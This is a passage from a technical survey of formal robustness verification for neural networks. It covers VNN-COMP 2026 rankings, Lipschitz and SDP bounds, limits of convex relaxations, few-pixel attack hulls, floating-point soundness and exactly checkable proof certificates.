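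The annual VNN-COMP competition runs all tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each incorrect one, and every benchmark counts equally toward the final score. The table shows the top six of the 13 tools in the 2026 main track. The 2025 rankings come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

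| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | new | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 878 | 898 | 1 |

The best tools again combined linear bound propagation on a graphics card with branch-and-bound. Incorrect answers, which include counterexamples that a tool claimed but did not supply, carry a large penalty. Before weighting, NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect answers cancel the points from 1,410 correct ones.

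These results provide little evidence about ellipsoids, because the competition normally states robustness problems as boxes. The 2026 edition introduced an input format that supports nonlinear operations, which should allow future problems to use ellipsoids. Network size is also a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. For example, the 2025 benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allowed only a single pixel to change.

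### Lipschitz certificates

A Lipschitz certificate divides the margin by the constant L. Once L is known, this takes only one run of the network, but finding a tight enough bound on L is hard.

The quickest way to estimate the Lipschitz constant is to multiply the norms of the weight matrices. For g, the product is 2.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, while the true constant is 1.25, so the product certifies a square of half-width 0.4 instead of 0.8. The Euclidean product is also twice the true constant. Both products are too large because the output layer would change most if all four hidden values rose together, and no change to the input can make them do so.

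Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, compute a tighter bound by writing the derivative of the network as a polynomial. The derivative v of a ReLU unit is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, which two polynomial constraints express exactly:

v(v − 1) = 0, (v − ½)z ≥ 0.

For a network with one hidden layer, weights W and b, and output weights c, the gradient is Wᵀ diag(v) c. The Lipschitz constant for ℓ∞ perturbations is then the largest value of

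tᵀWᵀ diag(v) c

over all allowed inputs and all t with tⱼ² ≤ 1. This is a polynomial optimisation problem, which Chen and colleagues relax into a sequence of SDPs. Like the sums of squares used for output ellipsoids, the later programs in the sequence are tighter but much larger. LipOpt, an earlier method based on linear programming, allows every v between 0 and 1 whatever the sign of z.

On a random network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden units, the second SDP in the sequence gave an upper bound of 2.68 on the Lipschitz constant in 9.8 seconds. LipOpt gave a bound of 4.68 in 71.5 seconds, and its tighter version ran out of memory. Random sampling gave a slope of 1.86, so the true constant lies between 1.86 and 2.68. The certified radius is inversely proportional to the upper bound, so the SDP's radius is 75 per cent larger than LipOpt's.

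The results are less conclusive with a second hidden layer. Chen and colleagues tested a network with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 units. The first SDP gave an upper bound of 2.05 in 174 seconds, while LipOpt gave 3.57 in 6.3 seconds. Sampling gave a lower bound of only 0.62, so the SDP's bound could be more than three times too high.

A user can also compute L for a neighbourhood of the input instead of for all inputs. The local constant is often smaller because fewer units can switch there. But it holds only inside the neighbourhood, so the certified radius is the smaller of the neighbourhood's radius and the margin divided by L.

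### A limit on convex relaxations

Faster computers and better bounds can't make a layer-by-layer convex relaxation complete. Mao and colleagues prove this with a network whose two inputs lie between −1 and 1. Its first two units are

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The lowest value that any input produces is 1.

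The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) give (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set that contains these two points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. No input produces (1, 1), but the later layers receive only the convex set, so the relaxation can't exclude that point. The best lower bound it can give is therefore 0. A classifier whose margin is this output minus 0.5 would be stable on the whole square, but no such relaxation could prove it.

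This limit applies to any method that passes a convex set from one layer to the next, whether the set is a box, a polytope or an ellipsoid, so it applies to SDP-CROWN too. Mao and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large. Treating any fixed number of neighbouring layers together doesn't remove the limit, and neither does replacing ReLU with sigmoid or tanh. The argument doesn't cover an SDP that keeps all the layers in one matrix, but that SDP has its own relaxation gap.

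Splitting the input region restores completeness. In the example, cutting the square along x₂ = 0 raises the best layerwise bound on each half from 0 to 2/3, which is enough to prove the classifier stable. Mao and colleagues also prove that one can rewrite any ReLU network with a polynomial number of extra units so that relaxing the units of each layer together is exact. Relaxations that treat each unit separately can't achieve this.

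### The method families side by side

For each method, the table lists the largest network with results reported in the work discussed here, though the method might handle larger ones.

| Method | Region certified | Guarantee | Classifier | What a failure means | Main cost | Largest network reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search across linear pieces (GeoCert, FGP) | Ball | Deterministic | Original | Usually out of time | Number of pieces | 3,000 hidden units |
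| Output ellipsoid from one SDP | Ball, ellipsoid or box | Deterministic | Original | Unstable, or enclosure too large | Matrix with a row per unit | 87 hidden units |
| Bound propagation (SDP-CROWN) | Ball or ellipsoid | Deterministic | Original | Unstable, or bounds too loose | Repeated passes through the network | 65,546 neurons |
| Volume maximisation | Box with a budget per feature | Deterministic | Original | Box smaller than necessary | Repeated bound propagation | 3,072 hidden units |
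| Lipschitz bound | Ball in the chosen norm | Deterministic | Original | Unstable, or constant too high | Estimating the constant | 65,546 neurons |
| Branch-and-bound | Usually a box or ball | Deterministic | Original | Out of time | Number of cases | 65,546 neurons |
| Randomized smoothing (ANCER) | Ellipsoid | Holds with a stated confidence; ANCER also needs its memory | Smoothed | Unstable, or vote too close | 100,000 runs per image | ResNet-50 |
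| Preimage polytopes (PREMAP) | Part of a box | Polytopes proved, volume estimated | Original | Some inputs undecided | Number of polytopes | 600 hidden units |

Accuracy figures from different rows are comparable only if the network, norm and radius are the same, as they are for the fully connected MNIST network in the SDP-CROWN experiments. On that network, branch-and-bound certified up to 12 percentage points more of the images than a Lipschitz bound, but took minutes per image instead of about a second. SDP-CROWN fell between the two in both the share of images certified and the time per image.

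Most other comparisons are misleading because the certificates cover different regions or different classifiers. On CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN certified 66.04 per cent over a box of half-width 2/255, whose corners are about 111/255 from the centre. SDP-CROWN certified a similar 63.5 per cent on its largest network, but over a ball of radius 8/255, which extends four times as far as the box along any single coordinate. ANCER certified 77 per cent at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, but for a smoothed classifier rather than the original network. SDP-CROWN certified about half of the images for smaller CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 24/255, less than a fifth of ANCER's.

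### Which region fits which perturbation?

A box is the natural choice when each pixel can change independently up to a limit. A ball suits perturbations whose total squared change is limited, and an ellipsoid suits those that tend to change several pixels together.

Suppose a linear margin has weight w on half of the 784 pixels of a digit and −w on the other half. Brightening every pixel by b leaves the margin unchanged. But the smallest uniform box that contains this change also contains the perturbation that darkens the first half and brightens the second, which lowers the margin by 784bw. The smallest ball that contains the change has radius 28b, and the worst perturbation in it lowers the margin by the same amount. An ellipsoid that is long only in the direction of uniform brightening lowers it by almost nothing. That ellipsoid is rotated relative to the pixel axes, so the axis-aligned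 ellipsoids from ANCER and SDP-CROWN can't represent it.

None of these shapes works well against an attacker who can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one black pixel white is a Euclidean change of 1. A ball that covers all changes to t pixels needs a radius of up to √t, and a box has to cover the whole space of images.

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) determines the smallest convex set that contains every image these changes can produce. This convex hull consists of all valid images whose pixel changes, each measured as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction, add up to at most t. Without the validity requirement, the same condition describes a stretched cross-polytope, which has sharp corners outside the range of pixel values.

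Volume is a poor guide to which of these sets to use. The set of perturbations has zero volume if t is smaller than the number of pixels, since the other pixels stay fixed. For 784 pixels and t = 3, the convex hull fills only about 10⁻¹⁵⁵⁶ of the box. The cross-polytope is larger than the hull by a factor of only 1 + 10⁻¹³⁵, yet it gives much looser bounds.

Suppose the margin is a linear function of the input, its value before the attack is 1, and an attacker can change two pixels. The most harmful change to one pixel lowers the margin by 0.6, and the most harmful change to each of four others lowers it by 0.2. The true lowest margin is 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2. The convex hull gives the same value, because a linear function is lowest at a corner of the hull and every corner is a permitted perturbation. The cross-polytope allows the worst pixel to change by twice its limit, which gives 1 − 2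 · 0.6 = −0.2. The box allows all five pixels to change and gives −0.4, so only the hull proves the prediction stable.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added the exact bound to GPUPoly, a bound-propagation verifier. CoVerD, a complete verifier for few-pixel attacks, calls GPUPoly repeatedly, and the change made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on CoVerD's most difficult benchmarks. The theorem also covers attacks that replace a few words in a sentence, if the classifier represents each word independently as a vector.

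### How far can a computed certificate be trusted?

A soundness proof assumes exact calculations, but an SDP solver stops when its errors fall below a tolerance. In the S-procedure, the remainder ξᵀRξ has to be non-negative, so R must have no negative eigenvalue. Suppose the solver reports a lowest margin of 0.00005 for a network with 784 inputs and 87 hidden units, but the smallest eigenvalue of R is −10⁻⁷. If each of the 872 entries of ξ lies between −1 and 1, the remainder can be as low as −872 · 10⁻⁷, or −0.0000872. The proved lower bound is then −0.0000372, so the prediction isn't certified. Subtracting the largest possible error from the reported margin makes the certificate sound, but leaves some stable predictions uncertified.

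Even an exact proof may not apply to the deployed network, which rounds its calculations. For example, let x lie between 0.9 and 1, and let the margin be

ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.5.

In exact arithmetic, the margin is x − 0.5, which is at least 0.4. In single precision, the sum x + 16,777,216 rounds to 16,777,216, because the next number the format can represent is 16,777,218. If the network then subtracts 16,777,216 and then 0.5, the margin is −0.5 for every x, and the network predicts the other class. Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, but smaller errors can still reverse a small margin. Szász and colleagues (2025), cited by George and colleagues, argue that a verifier that is sound for the real-valued network can be unsound for the deployed one.

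Errors also arise when software converts a network from one format to another. The verifier often analyses an exported copy, and George and colleagues warn that the copy can treat padding, masks or the order of dimensions differently. The certificate may then be correct for the copy but not for the network in use.

The competition shows how common implementation errors are. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955, and nnenum, which had competed before, gave 58. These counts may be too low, because a false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some answers that counted as proofs weren't intended as proofs. In 2025, SobolBox's developer described its positive answers, which rest on sampled points, as "high-confidence but unsound", and NNV included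 a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Rounding can make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints slightly, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly and ran the network in a fixed software environment. If the output missed its constraint by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but its answer could not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference calculation also rounds, so the result for a borderline case can depend on the software.

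### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier can also output its proof for a much simpler program to check. Gokavarapu describes certificates for this purpose that consist only of fractions, which a computer can add and multiply without rounding.

Suppose we want to prove g stable on the box where |x₁| and |x₂| are at most 1/2. In the first quadrant, an input with a margin of zero or less would have to satisfy

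−x₁ − x₂/4 ≤ −1, x₁ ≤ 1/2 and x₂ ≤ 1/2.

Multiplying these inequalities by 1, 1 and 1/4 and adding them cancels the variables and leaves 0 ≤ −3/8, which is false, so no such input exists. The three multipliers are called a Farkas certificate. The checker only has to confirm that the multipliers are non-negative, that the variables cancel, and that the right-hand side is negative. The result doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers or whether its own calculations were accurate.

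A different set of multipliers can prove a bound instead of a contradiction. Adding x₁ ≤ 1/2 to one quarter of the inequality x₂ ≤ 1/2 gives x₁ + x₂/4 ≤ 5/8, so the margin in this quadrant is at least 3/8. A branch-and-bound proof needs a certificate for each case, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole region. Gokavarapu shows that a contradiction among inequalities in d variables never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers. This limits the size of each certificate, but the full proof still grows with the number of cases.

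These certificates cover only linear inequalities, so an ellipsoid from the S-procedure would need an additional check that the matrix R has no negative eigenvalue. If the weights are fractions, a program can compute R exactly and do this check by exact elimination. Solvers tend to return matrices with eigenvalues very close to zero, and rounding the weights to fractions can make one of these negative. One would have to solve for a slightly larger ellipsoid to leave room for this rounding.

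TorchLean, by George and colleagues, checks certificates in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small core program verifies every proof. The user defines the network once, and TorchLean runs, trains and verifies it from that definition. It can interpret the definition in exact, single-precision or interval arithmetic, which makes explicit which version of the network a theorem describes. The dimensions of each array are part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have mismatched dimensions.

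TorchLean lets an external verifier do the computationally intensive search, then checks the result against the network's definition using interval bounds or linear bounds of the kind that CROWN computes. Its proofs don't cover the code that runs on a graphics card, which George and colleagues treat as an external component. A user who deploys the network on a graphics card therefore still has to trust that the code's calculations match the definition.
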